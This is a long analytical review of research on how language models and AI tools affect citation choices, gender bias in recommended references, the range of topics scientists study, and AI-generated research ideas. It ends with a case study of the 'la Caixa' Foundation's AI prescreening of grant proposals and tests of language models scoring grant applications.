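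To test whether any competent reader of those abstracts would make the same choices, Alemohammad and colleagues gave the task to eight experts in the field, who completed 53 of the 120 panels under the same limit. The experts' twelve most cited papers received 18.9% of their citations, compared with 18.7% for random choice on those panels. (The random figure is higher here because chance has more effect when there are fewer citations.) The experts left two papers uncited, compared with about 1.6 expected by chance. On the same panels, the models' top twelve received 24.5% to 31.9%, and the models left 8 to 26 papers uncited. Because the experts had only picked papers while the models had also written text, the researchers had the models repeat the task without writing. The models' citations were still about as concentrated.

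The human comparison is the weakest part of the experiment. One expert completed 41 of the 53 panels and seven others completed the remaining 12, so the result mostly describes one person. The result did not change when the researchers left out the main annotator, but that left only 12 panels. The experts' choices may have looked random because they had no firm preferences, because their preferences cancelled out, or because they did not try very hard. The researchers calculated that the test could have missed a shared preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

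The finding that models concentrate their citations doesn't depend on the experts, since it rests on the comparison with random choice. But a careful reviewer wouldn't choose at random either, because some papers are more useful than others and should be cited more often. The experiment shows that the models have strong and stable preferences, but it can't show that those preferences are bad.

### One ranking shared by eleven models

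The eleven models mostly favoured the same papers, so people who use different models may still cite a narrow range of work. The researchers calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than it would have by choosing at random. The average correlation between two models was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for noise. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely (0.63 to 0.70) as models from the same company (0.77 to 0.83).

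The researchers also ran a principal component analysis, which finds common patterns across sets of numbers. One pattern accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation across the models. In effect, the models share a single ranking of the 120 papers, with small individual differences. All eleven models cited the same 2.5% of the papers shown, which would almost never happen if they chose independently, and 19% of the papers went uncited.

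The shared ranking favours work on the core method and its theory over applications. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* ranks near the top, and a paper on 3D object detection near the bottom. To check that the models were responding to content, Alemohammad and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini reworded titles and abstracts, and its preferences barely changed. They also paired each title and abstract with the invented authors, year and list position of a different paper, and the preference followed the text. Content explained about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's ranking.

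Neither test shows where the ranking comes from, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have learned in training which of these papers researchers cite, and may recognise them even after a rewrite. Or they may have learned how citable abstracts usually read.

Language models tend to choose the same papers, which limits how much mixing models can reduce the overlap between their lists. This is a measured case of algorithmic monoculture. Two lists of ten papers drawn at random from 120 share 0.83 papers on average (10 × 10 ÷ 120). Two lists by the same model shared about 0.50 more. When the lists came evenly from all eleven models, this excess fell to 0.36, a 28% reduction. The best possible blend still left about 55% of the excess, and its reduction came mainly from dropping the eight models whose choices were most concentrated. Using only the least concentrated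 model left 60%.

### Twelve rounds of models citing models

Papers that models help to write become part of the literature that other models read. To imitate this, the researchers ran the experiment for 12 rounds with four OpenAI and four Google models, leaving out the Claude models because they could not keep to the limit of ten citations. The 120 pieces a model wrote in each round joined the pool for the next. By the last round the pool held 1,440 papers, and a panel of 30 contained, on average, only 2.5 real papers.

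When a real paper appeared, the models cited it 33% of the time in the first round and 63% in the last. The model with the strongest preference reached 92%. Even so, real papers received only 15.6% of all citations by the end.

Even if a model's preference for real papers over AI-written ones stays constant, replacing real papers with AI-written ones can raise each remaining real paper's chance of being cited while lowering real papers' total share of citations. Suppose a model picks one paper out of 30 and is three times as likely to pick any given real paper as any given AI-written one. If all 30 are real, each has a 3.3% chance, and together they get every citation. If two are real and 28 are AI-written, each real paper has an 8.8% chance (3 out of 34), because most of the other papers are now ones the model is less likely to pick. But since only two real papers are left, together they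 get less than 18% of the citations.

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the competition explanation within individual rounds, where chance decided how many real papers each panel contained. A real paper received fewer citations in panels that held more real rivals. In the model with the clearest effect, each extra rival lowered its chance of a citation by about three percentage points, but in some models the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The results support the explanation but don't show why models prefer the real papers, which may simply be better.

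These rounds lack the popularity feedback of the Music Lab, because the computer drew every panel at random and a citation never changed a paper's chance of appearing again. The researchers describe the process as a fixed preference applied to a growing pool of papers. Only content carries over between rounds, because each model writes from the papers it has just seen, and that influence fades. In the final round, models cited the first generation of AI-written papers 40% of the times they appeared, the second 33%, and most later ones about 28%.

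A search engine that ranks papers by citations would add the missing feedback loop. Chupilkin's agents, some of which could see earlier picks, did converge on fewer papers, so the twelve rounds may understate how much models converge in real use.

The models agreed much less about AI-written papers than about real ones, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.68. They may have learned a consensus about the real papers in training, but the AI-written papers may also be too similar to one another to rank consistently. These results come from one machine learning topic and a narrow range of writing tasks. The experiment also gave the models the candidate papers, so it does not measure what a search tool would find or which suggestions an author would keep.

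### What researchers who use AI cite

Evidence from real papers seems to point the other way. Kusumegi and colleagues linked 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science) to 101.6 million citations, and found that authors with signs of AI writing cited newer works and more books than similar authors without them. To detect AI writing, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They counted an author as an AI user from the first abstract that resembled the rewritten ones.

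The change in books was not significant on SSRN. The works that AI users cited had 2.3% fewer citations, a small change in the opposite direction from what Algaba and colleagues would lead us to expect.

The way they date AI use has drawn criticism. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Outcome-triggered treatment timing and spurious event-study dynamics*, point out that an author who submits five papers in a month is more likely to trigger the detector than one who submits a single paper. An author's first detection therefore tends to fall in a busy month, and the months before it are by definition months without a detection. Comparing the two periods can show a rise in output that AI did not cause. Renault and colleagues found similar rises when they flagged papers at random or flagged those with a neutral word such as "theory" in the abstract.

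They challenged the finding that authors produced more papers after adopting AI, but they did not examine the results on citations. Kusumegi and colleagues made the same point in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), and showed that some association with output remained after they removed the problem. Their citation analysis uses the same adoption dates, so it is not entirely separate from the problem. But the error depends on how many papers an author writes, and there is no obvious reason it would make the references newer or less famous. The Bing comparison does not use adoption dates.

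A study of health informatics also points to broader citation. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 69,209 papers and found that those with signs of AI writing had longer reference lists, covering a wider range of topics, than other papers from the same period. They caution that longer, more varied lists may also contain more citations that have little to do with the argument.

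These findings are compatible with the experiments, partly because the tools differed. Algaba and Liu tested models without a search engine, whereas Bing's chatbot could search the web and find recent or obscure documents. Authors also decide which references to keep. If they had copied references from a model's memory, the citation counts of the works they cited should have risen sharply, but they fell slightly. Most authors in the data were probably using AI to write or search while still choosing their references themselves.

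The studies also measured different things. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age, type and fame of the works that researchers cite, which can shift towards newer and lesser-known work even while researchers' choices become more alike. Alemohammad and colleagues measured that similarity directly, by how often separate reference lists contain the same papers. The experiment on distillation papers involved no classics, so its models converged on papers of moderate fame. Similarly, each list in health informatics could cover more topics while different authors' lists became more alike. None of these studies compared the lists of different authors working on the same topic before and after they adopted AI, which could settle the question.

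### Whose papers the models choose

A model can favour some authors over others on grounds other than citation counts. He (2025), in *Who Gets Cited?*, tested for gender bias using 660 articles from 22 fields and their real references. The experiment replaced the names of the references' authors with invented ones, so that the same paper appeared sometimes with male authors and sometimes with female ones. Four models then picked the most relevant references, usually ten, from pools of 20 to 48.

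GPT-4o favoured papers with male author names. The gap was widest when authors were in the minority in their pool, with papers by men in mostly female pools about 9% more likely to be picked than papers by women in mostly male pools. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku instead favoured whichever gender made up most of the pool, by about 3% to 6%. When a pool held equal numbers of men and women, no model showed a significant bias. Telling the models to ignore gender made little difference. Leaving out the names would be simpler, though authorship is sometimes relevant when choosing a reference.

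*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of such bias. The researchers asked models for 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI and compared the answers with lists they compiled from citation counts and their own judgment. The models did not name more men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries than the comparison lists did. But if citations already favour those groups, a model that copies the pattern will pass this test. A comparison of short lists could also easily miss a 9% difference, which He could detect by changing only the names across thousands of choices. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

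The evidence on geography is indirect. *Remembering Unequally*, a 2025 study, found that models reconstruct co-author lists less accurately for less-cited researchers and for those from underrepresented regions. The study tested memory rather than citation, but a tool that suggests papers from memory would probably overlook the same researchers.

Models might also help little-known researchers who have no connection to a paper's author, provided the models know their work. Liu and colleagues mapped the co-authorship network of 2.1 million researchers. Authors often cited people close to them in that network, especially to support a claim, while the models chose people further away. In the larger study by Algaba and colleagues, GPT-4o also cited an author's own earlier papers less often than the author did.

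In the distillation experiment, the invented author names and years explained about 5% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's choices, even though they carried no information. Most of that effect came from the surnames. The length of the name and its first letter did not account for it, and the researchers did not test whether gender or apparent nationality did. Running more trials shrank most of the other random influences but not this one, because each paper kept the same invented name throughout. Real papers also keep their authors' names, so an effect like this would not average out over many searches.

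## AI research tools and the range of topics scientists study

Search engines and citation tools affect which existing papers people read, but AI research tools can affect which papers get written, because they make some problems faster to study than others. Suppose a biologist could either classify cells in microscope images or study a rare disease, and each project would take a year. An AI tool cuts the image project to four months but can't help with the disease, because too few patients have been recorded to train it. The biologist can now publish three papers on cells in the time it takes to publish one on the disease. If thousands of biologists sensibly choose the faster work, the field studies fewer topics, even though nobody rejected the slower projects or ranked them low.

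To study how AI tools affect the range of topics scientists work on, researchers can only compare the topics of papers that used AI with those of papers that did not. They have no search results to shuffle, as a search engine's operator does, and no low-scored proposals to support at random, as a funder does.

### Finding the papers that used AI

In January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues published such a comparison in *Nature*, titled *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods instead of using them. One of the four researchers, James Evans, also wrote the 2008 study that found citations narrowing as journals went online.

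The researchers trained BERT, a language model, on papers from AI journals and conferences, then used it to classify every paper from its title and abstract. Experts labelled 1,320 papers, three people to each, and the classifier's F1 score against those labels was 0.875. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, and recall, the share of AI papers that the classifier flagged. If both were 0.875, one flagged paper in eight would be a mistake, and the classifier would miss one AI paper in eight.

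Precision also depends on how common AI papers are. The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. If AI papers made up a larger share of the experts' sample, more than one in eight flagged papers could be mistakes. Such mistakes would put non-AI papers in the AI group, which would tend to make differences between the groups look smaller.

### Gains for individual scientists

AI papers received almost twice as many citations a year as other papers. Scientists who had published at least one AI paper produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who had not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Those who began in junior roles could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years instead of 8.70, which is 1.37 years sooner. (The researchers counted the last author of a paper as its project leader.)

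These figures overstate what AI does for a career. A scientist counts as an adopter after one AI paper, and scientists who publish a lot have more chances to write one. Supplementary notes to the preprint *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) give a fairer comparison, matching 11,019 scientists who took up AI in their third year with 1,926 who never did but had received similar numbers of citations up to then. By their tenth year, the adopters received 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. This comparison may not account for differences in ambition or funding, but it puts the likely gain far below a tripling of output.

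### Knowledge extent

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model called SPECTER 2.0 to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, and papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each discipline, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random and averaged their coordinates to find the centre of the group. The knowledge extent is the straight-line distance from that centre to the most distant paper:

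KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖, with c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

where pᵢ is the position of paper i, c is the centre and n is the number of papers. They did the same for 1,000 non-AI papers and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The samples had to be equal because a larger group is more likely to include a very distant paper.

The median knowledge extent of AI papers, a measure of the range of topics they cover, was 4.63% smaller than that of non-AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

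Knowledge extent is the distance from a group's centre to its farthest paper, so a single paper determines each measurement. Five papers at positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a line have their centre at 4 and an extent of 4. If the papers at 2 and 6 both move to 4, the group is much more concentrated, but its extent is still 4. Knowledge extent therefore describes the edge of a field better than it describes where most people work. The researchers also calculated each group's entropy, which reflects how evenly the papers are spread, and AI papers were more clustered by that measure too.

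### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same work cite one another. If n papers cite an original paper, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links between them, and "follow-on engagement" is the percentage of those links that exist. Ten citing papers have 45 possible links, so 9 actual links give an engagement of 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which would leave about 7 links in this example. The researchers use the term "lonely crowds" for papers that cite the same popular work without building on each other.

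The researchers suspect that low engagement among papers citing the same original leads to duplicated work. Among these papers, the closest pairs that did not cite each other were 77% closer in topic than the closest pairs that did. But the sample contained about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them, and a larger set will usually contain a closer pair. Papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, so low engagement did not mean that each AI paper led to narrower research.

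### Movement towards data

The researchers think the contraction occurs because AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use it move towards data-rich problems. They estimated how much data each topic had by counting words such as "data" and "dataset" in titles and abstracts. The correlation between this count and the share of papers using AI was 0.24 in the era of conventional machine learning (1980 to 2014), 0.36 in the deep learning era (2015 to 2022) and 0.43 since then. A topic's earlier citations and its funding had almost no relationship with AI use.

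A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation between topics. People who use AI also tend to mention datasets in their abstracts, so some topics may look rich in data because they contain many AI papers. According to the preprint's notes, AI papers covered a narrower range within each of ten tiers of topics sorted by amount of data, so movement towards data-rich topics can't be the whole explanation.

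Shared vocabulary may also be part of the explanation. Papers that use neural networks all mention neural networks, so a model that reads titles and abstracts may place them closer together even when they study different problems.

### Separating AI's effect from selection

Some problems suited AI before anyone applied it to them. For example, a radiologist who had always studied X-rays might have started using AI to read them in 2016. The radiologist's later papers would then count as AI papers. Because medical imaging is only one part of medicine, AI papers would cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of the field, even though no one had changed what they study. The matched comparison of careers can't settle whether this explains the contraction, because it tracked scientists' citations and output but not their topics. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish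 cause.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), an independent study, found a similar association. It used a language model to separate papers that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it, across 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, and found that AI-based research was more concentrated in a few topics. The agreement makes it less likely that the earlier result comes from one classifier or one measure of breadth, but the study compares the same two kinds of paper and has the same selection problem.

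According to the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%. That figure comes from comparing equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers, but AI papers are less than 1% of the total. The range of topics across science shrinks only if AI papers replace work on other topics, not if scientists write them in addition to their other work.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) measures the diversity of whole fields over time by the average difference between the terms in their papers. Diversity was flat in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but that decline began well before language models arrived and has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences, diversity fell faster after 2022, but most of the decline disappeared when 105 stock phrases were removed, so it came mostly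 from more similar wording and much less from changes in subject.

The best causal evidence comes from AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that widened scientists' attention by predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which otherwise has to be worked out by experiment. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins whose structure was already known with proteins whose structure was not. Basic research on the proteins without known structures rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others. The sudden release and the comparison group make this stronger evidence than the contrast between AI and non-AI papers, although it concerns one tool in one area. Early-stage drug development has not yet shifted towards the proteins that had lacked known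 structures.

Both results fit the idea that scientists move to problems that have become easier to study. Most AI tools need data, so they make it easier to study problems that already have it. AlphaFold, by contrast, supplied data for proteins that had none. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise expect the returns to AI tools to vary between fields and stages of research, and human judgment to matter most where data are sparse.

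### How much a small contraction matters

The 4.63% is a difference in distance, so it does not mean 4.63% fewer topics. A circle with a radius 4.63% smaller has 9% less area, and a sphere has 13% less volume. With 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives no useful number, so the figure is best read as showing the direction of the difference, not its size.

It is also unclear whether a narrower field does worse. In the preprint's notes, Hao and colleagues compare 252 subfields and find almost no relationship between a subfield's knowledge extent and its average citations or disruption score, which measures how far its papers open new directions instead of developing old ones. They take this as evidence that breadth does no harm, but it is equally good evidence that narrowness does no harm, at least on those two measures.

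The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Claims about AI and science* (2026), called the numbers context-specific and said the contraction in topics need not be bad. Hao and colleagues partly agree, accepting that overlapping work can help with replication and produce practical solutions sooner. But they worry that science could settle on the best answers in familiar areas and stop looking elsewhere. They expect questions with little data, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, to receive less attention.

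Evans has defended this concern in interviews. He told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, "It is fine if some people do it," but said that if everyone does, they compete over ever smaller improvements. In Riddle (2026), *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*, he called it a public goods problem because each scientist gains from a choice that harms the whole field. He thinks funders could correct the trend by paying for data collection in neglected areas and supporting work that AI can't yet speed up. AlphaFold's effect on neglected proteins suggests that supplying missing data can work.

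Scientists as a group can study a narrower range of topics even as their individual papers become more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, analysed over a million publications and scored each on novelty and citations. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms. If a thousand researchers each apply image recognition to a different disease, every paper may combine knowledge in an unusual way, but the papers may still resemble one another.

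### Old methods and current models

The most common AI methods in the *Nature* study included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique for summarising data. Most of the AI in the study is therefore not what people now mean by the word. The researchers repeated their analysis on the 4.8 million papers published since 2023 and found the same patterns, though they caution that these results may be weaker because there is less data. Their classifier detects AI only when a paper's title or abstract points to it, so a biologist who asks a chatbot for ideas and doesn't mention it counts as a non-AI scientist.

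Evidence on what happened to whole fields after ChatGPT is mixed. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, which Evans also co-authored, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They measured breadth as the average distance from the centre, which depends less on outliers than knowledge extent does. The range of topics in medicine grew after language models arrived, then contracted. The study has no comparison group of fields without language models, and the stock phrases that accounted for most of the decline in the life sciences could also have affected this result.

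Newer AI models could also have the opposite effect from older ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises an economic model by Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things scientists already know. In his model, moderately capable AI leads scientists to work more within familiar areas by making that work easier, but AI that can bridge wide gaps leads them to attempt more novel research. If Gans is right, forty years of data on weaker tools would be of little use for predicting the effects of stronger ones.

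### Research ideas from language models

Language models can also suggest what to study, and experiments can test those suggestions more directly than publication records can. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from cryo-electron microscopy to offshore wind power. They used five idea-generating systems, ranging from a single prompt to Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose competing hypotheses and rank them. They ran each system on five models, the most capable of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They started every run with five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and asked for novel ideas.

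Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers that served as starting points, a gap of 7.5%. AI ideas were less varied in 11 of 12 fields, all but mathematics. GPT-5.4's ideas varied least, at 0.518 against 0.585 for its human comparison, so a stronger model did not produce more varied ideas. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, which closes about a third of the gap with the human papers. Ideas from two different systems were about as far apart, at 0.572.

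The AI ideas also stayed closer to their starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question that the starting papers did not contain, while 90.4% introduced a new method. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in distance, because scientists often cite a paper without trying to build on it. Some of the similarity among AI ideas may also come from their format, since the systems followed a fixed structure and the human papers came from many authors.

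Bao and colleagues controlled the starting point more closely. From 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, they extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and its hypotheses. They then gave 26 models each puzzle and its background without the hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were research agents. The ordinary models produced the most similar hypotheses for a given paper. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range, but the researchers could not firmly conclude whether that range was wider or narrower than that of human scientists.

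This doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.4's poor showing, because Bao and colleagues compared models answering the same puzzle, while Tang and Yang compared ideas across a whole research area. Together, the studies give good evidence that ordinary models converge, but they don't settle whether reasoning models do. Neither study includes models released after mid-2026.

All 26 models proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than human scientists. Bao and colleagues attribute this to training data, since scientists rarely publish null results. A field that relied on these models for ideas would be less likely to check whether a supposed effect exists.

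A wider range of suggestions may not help much if scientists pick the familiar ones. In the same study, 6,749 of the preprints' authors rated hypotheses that models had written for their papers. They were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, although they rated those ideas as less novel. An idea's plausibility counted more than twice as much as its novelty.

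## The "la Caixa" Foundation: removing grant proposals before peer review

At the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, an AI system now influences which grant proposals expert reviewers see. The Foundation's CaixaResearch Health programme funds biomedical research in Spain and Portugal. A single institution can win up to €500,000 over three years, and a group of two to five up to €1 million. About one application in twenty succeeds.

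Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the Foundation and for two companies it hired, but they are open about the system's mistakes. Before the system, staff checked that proposals met the formal requirements, and outside experts then scored every eligible one from 1 to 8. The best went on to interviews, where committees chose the winners. The AI screens proposals after the formal check and before the expert review.

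### Three models and a unanimous vote

Three small language models, two versions of BioLinkBERT and one of BioELECTRA, each process the scientific text of a proposal. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, adds that this text excludes personal data and any section on the team's research background.

The Foundation trained the models on proposals from earlier rounds and the scores that outside experts gave them. It sorted those proposals into three classes by score. In 2023, the bottom class scored below 5.54, the top class scored above 6.19, and the middle class held the rest. Each model learned to predict from a proposal's text which class the experts' scores had put it in.

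The classes are so close together that if one of three reviewers gives two points less, the average falls by 0.67, enough to move a proposal from just inside the top class to the bottom one. The scores are also a poor guide to which of the best proposals will win. In 2020, the 12 finalists in each field moved an average of 3.79 places between the experts' ranking and the interview ranking, compared with the 3.97 places expected from random shuffling. But the screen only has to find the weakest proposals, which is easier than ranking the strongest.

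The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 trial with 546 proposals, at least one model put 216 of them in the bottom class, at least two put 160 there, and all three put 116 there. On average, each model therefore picked about 30% of the proposals. If their choices had been independent, all three would have agreed on only about 15. The Foundation wants some agreement, since some proposals are weak. But models that learned from the same scores probably share some of their mistakes too, so requiring all three to agree gives less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent.

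The Foundation retrains the models every year with data from the latest round. A proposal that the screen removed has no score from outside experts, so Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to count it as an example of the bottom class. If the models flag a proposal because it uses an unfamiliar method, and the people who check it agree, the next year's training data would include one more example of a bad proposal with that method, although no outside expert reviewed it. In the lending example of Valdrighi and colleagues, the model learned nothing from the applicants it rejected, whereas these models would learn to treat their own rejections as correct.

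### The people who check the flags

Two people who have served on the programme's earlier selection committees read each flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, it goes to the outside experts like any other. European data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the Foundation treats a flag as a recommendation. (CRANE, a British funding call, took the opposite approach and let AI reject applicants without human review.)

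The two checkers know that the models have flagged the proposals they read. At a workshop after the trial, they said this might keep them from judging a proposal neutrally. The Foundation replied that hiding the flags would leave them with as much work as a full review. It also reminded them that sending a weak proposal to the experts does much less harm than rejecting a good one.

The checkers reinstated 26% of the proposals that the models flagged in the 2022 trial, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025, so they don't approve the models' flags automatically. But these figures don't show how many of the other flagged proposals the checkers would have rejected without seeing a flag.

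Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that the Foundation tells applicants about the screen and lets them opt out. The Foundation also has charts that show which sections of a proposal lowered its score, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered explanation the system's main weakness and wanted to give rejected applicants more useful feedback. In 2024, applicants whose proposals the checkers rejected could not contest the decision or revise and resubmit in response to the checkers' comments. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) lists a project on explanations and public access to the algorithm among the Foundation's plans for 2025.

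### A trial that removed nothing

The 2022 trial is the best evidence on the system because the Foundation ran the screen in secret and still sent every proposal to the outside experts. It could therefore see what happened in the normal process to the proposals that the models and checkers would have removed.

Of the 116 proposals that all three models flagged, the checkers reinstated 30 and rejected 86. None of the 30 reached the interviews, but one of the 86 won funding. The checkers also read 13 proposals that no model had flagged and rejected one that went on to win. These two winners were very different from the projects that usually succeed in the programme. The experts had disagreed about the one the models flagged because some thought its impact would be too local.

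At the programme's usual success rate of about 5%, about six of the 116 flagged proposals would have won grants, but only one did. A result that low would happen by chance only about one time in 50, so the models were finding weaker proposals. There is less evidence for the human checks. The only winner was among the proposals the checkers rejected, and all those they rescued failed, though with one winner that could easily be bad luck.

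CDTI, Spain's national innovation agency, is also using a large shadow experiment, designed with its partners, to find out whether AI improves funding decisions, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's *Neotec Shadow Experiment*.

### What 76 rejections could hide

The Foundation lost the check that the trial provided when it began removing proposals in 2023. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which summarizes an article in *Nature*, gives the figures for a later round. The models flagged 122 of 714 applications, the checkers reinstated 46, and the Foundation rejected the other 76. Outside experts reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, and 34 won funding. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* confirms that these are the results of the 2025 call.

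Nobody knows how many of the 76 would have won, which is the problem of selective labels. Of the 638 proposals that the experts reviewed, 34 (5.3%) won. If the 76 had been equally good, about four of them (76 × 0.053) would have won. That assumption is pessimistic, because three models and two people had all judged the 76 weak.

If instead 1% of the rejected proposals were good enough to win, the chance that none of the 76 would win would be 0.99^76, or 0.47. Even if the Foundation sent all 76 to the experts, it would have only a 53% chance of finding a winner. To have a 95% chance, it would need to review about 300 rejected proposals, or roughly four years' worth.

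A full review of one year's rejections could still detect a very bad screen. If the true rate of winners among rejected proposals were 5.3%, reviewers would find at least one 98% of the time, so finding none would be strong evidence that the screen does better than chance. The review could not distinguish a screen that rejects one good project a year from one that rejects none.

The 2022 trial suggests a rate of 1 in 86, or 1.2%, which would mean about one lost winner among the 76. This estimate rests on a single case, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%. Because the number of awards is limited, a rejected winner would have taken the place of another project. The loss to science is only the difference in value between the two, which may be small if they are of similar quality. The loss is larger if the screen consistently removes the same kind of project,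 and the one known case was an unusual proposal.

The published results also allow a rough check for gender bias, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues said the Foundation should monitor. In the 2025 and 2026 rounds combined, the screening stage removed 11.5% of proposals led by women (77 of 667) and 9.0% of those led by men (75 of 837). These figures include one proposal withdrawn after the models flagged it. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten. The gap was bigger among the outside experts, who shortlisted 10.8% of the women's proposals they reviewed and 15.2% of the men's. The models learn from these experts' scores, so they could pick up such a pattern through a proposal's topic or style, even without seeing a name.

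### The funder's case

The Foundation wants to save reviewers' time. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works there, told *Nature* that "it is difficult to find good reviewers" and that they refuse if the workload is too big. Reviewers had complained that the Foundation often sent them immature proposals. Each proposal needs at least three expert reviews, so removing 76 in 2025 saved at least 228 reviews. The two checkers had to make 244 much shorter assessments to do this.

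| Round | Submitted | Flagged | Reinstated | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial, on paper only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 | 15.8% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 12.8% |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 10.6% |
| 2026 | 800 | not published | not published | 78 | 9.8% |

The saving is small compared with the growth in applications. CaixaResearch's *Results of the Call* for 2026 lists 721 proposals sent to outside experts, up from 430 in 2023. Applications rose by 62% over those three years, while the screen removed a smaller share of them. At the workshop, some of the checkers doubted that the system was worth the effort and suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. The Foundation rejected the idea because about 30% of the proposals reaching the experts were still immature, and it feared that a lottery would fund some of them.

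Other funders face the same pressure. Applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to an analysis covered in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The institute's researchers think generative AI explains a significant part of the rise, but accept that other causes are possible. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that the award rate at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public funder, has fallen from 36% to 19% since 2017.

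### How well language models score proposals elsewhere

The Foundation's models learned from its past scores. Other researchers have tested general-purpose language models without such training. In the largest of these tests, *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) used 2,267 applications to four UKRI calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI kept the applications on a secure system without internet access, so the researchers could use only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose six, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

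The researchers gave the models the funder's assessment criteria and the parts of each application that described its aims and approach. They asked for a score several times with slightly different wording and averaged the scores. The scores were too high and too close together to use directly, so the researchers compared rankings. Their measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

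Google's Gemma 3 27B did best, with an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores. If a funder used it to choose between two proposals, it would agree with the reviewers 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Mean scores are easier to match than a single reviewer's scores because individual quirks partly cancel out. Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, slightly lower than the reviewers' correlation with one another, which was 0.24.

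It agreed much less with the panels that make the final choice. Its correlation was 0.17 with the panel members' average and 0.14 with individual members, who had a correlation of 0.38 with one another. Panel members had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably made their scores more alike. They also scored only the proposals that had passed the first stage, which are harder to tell apart.

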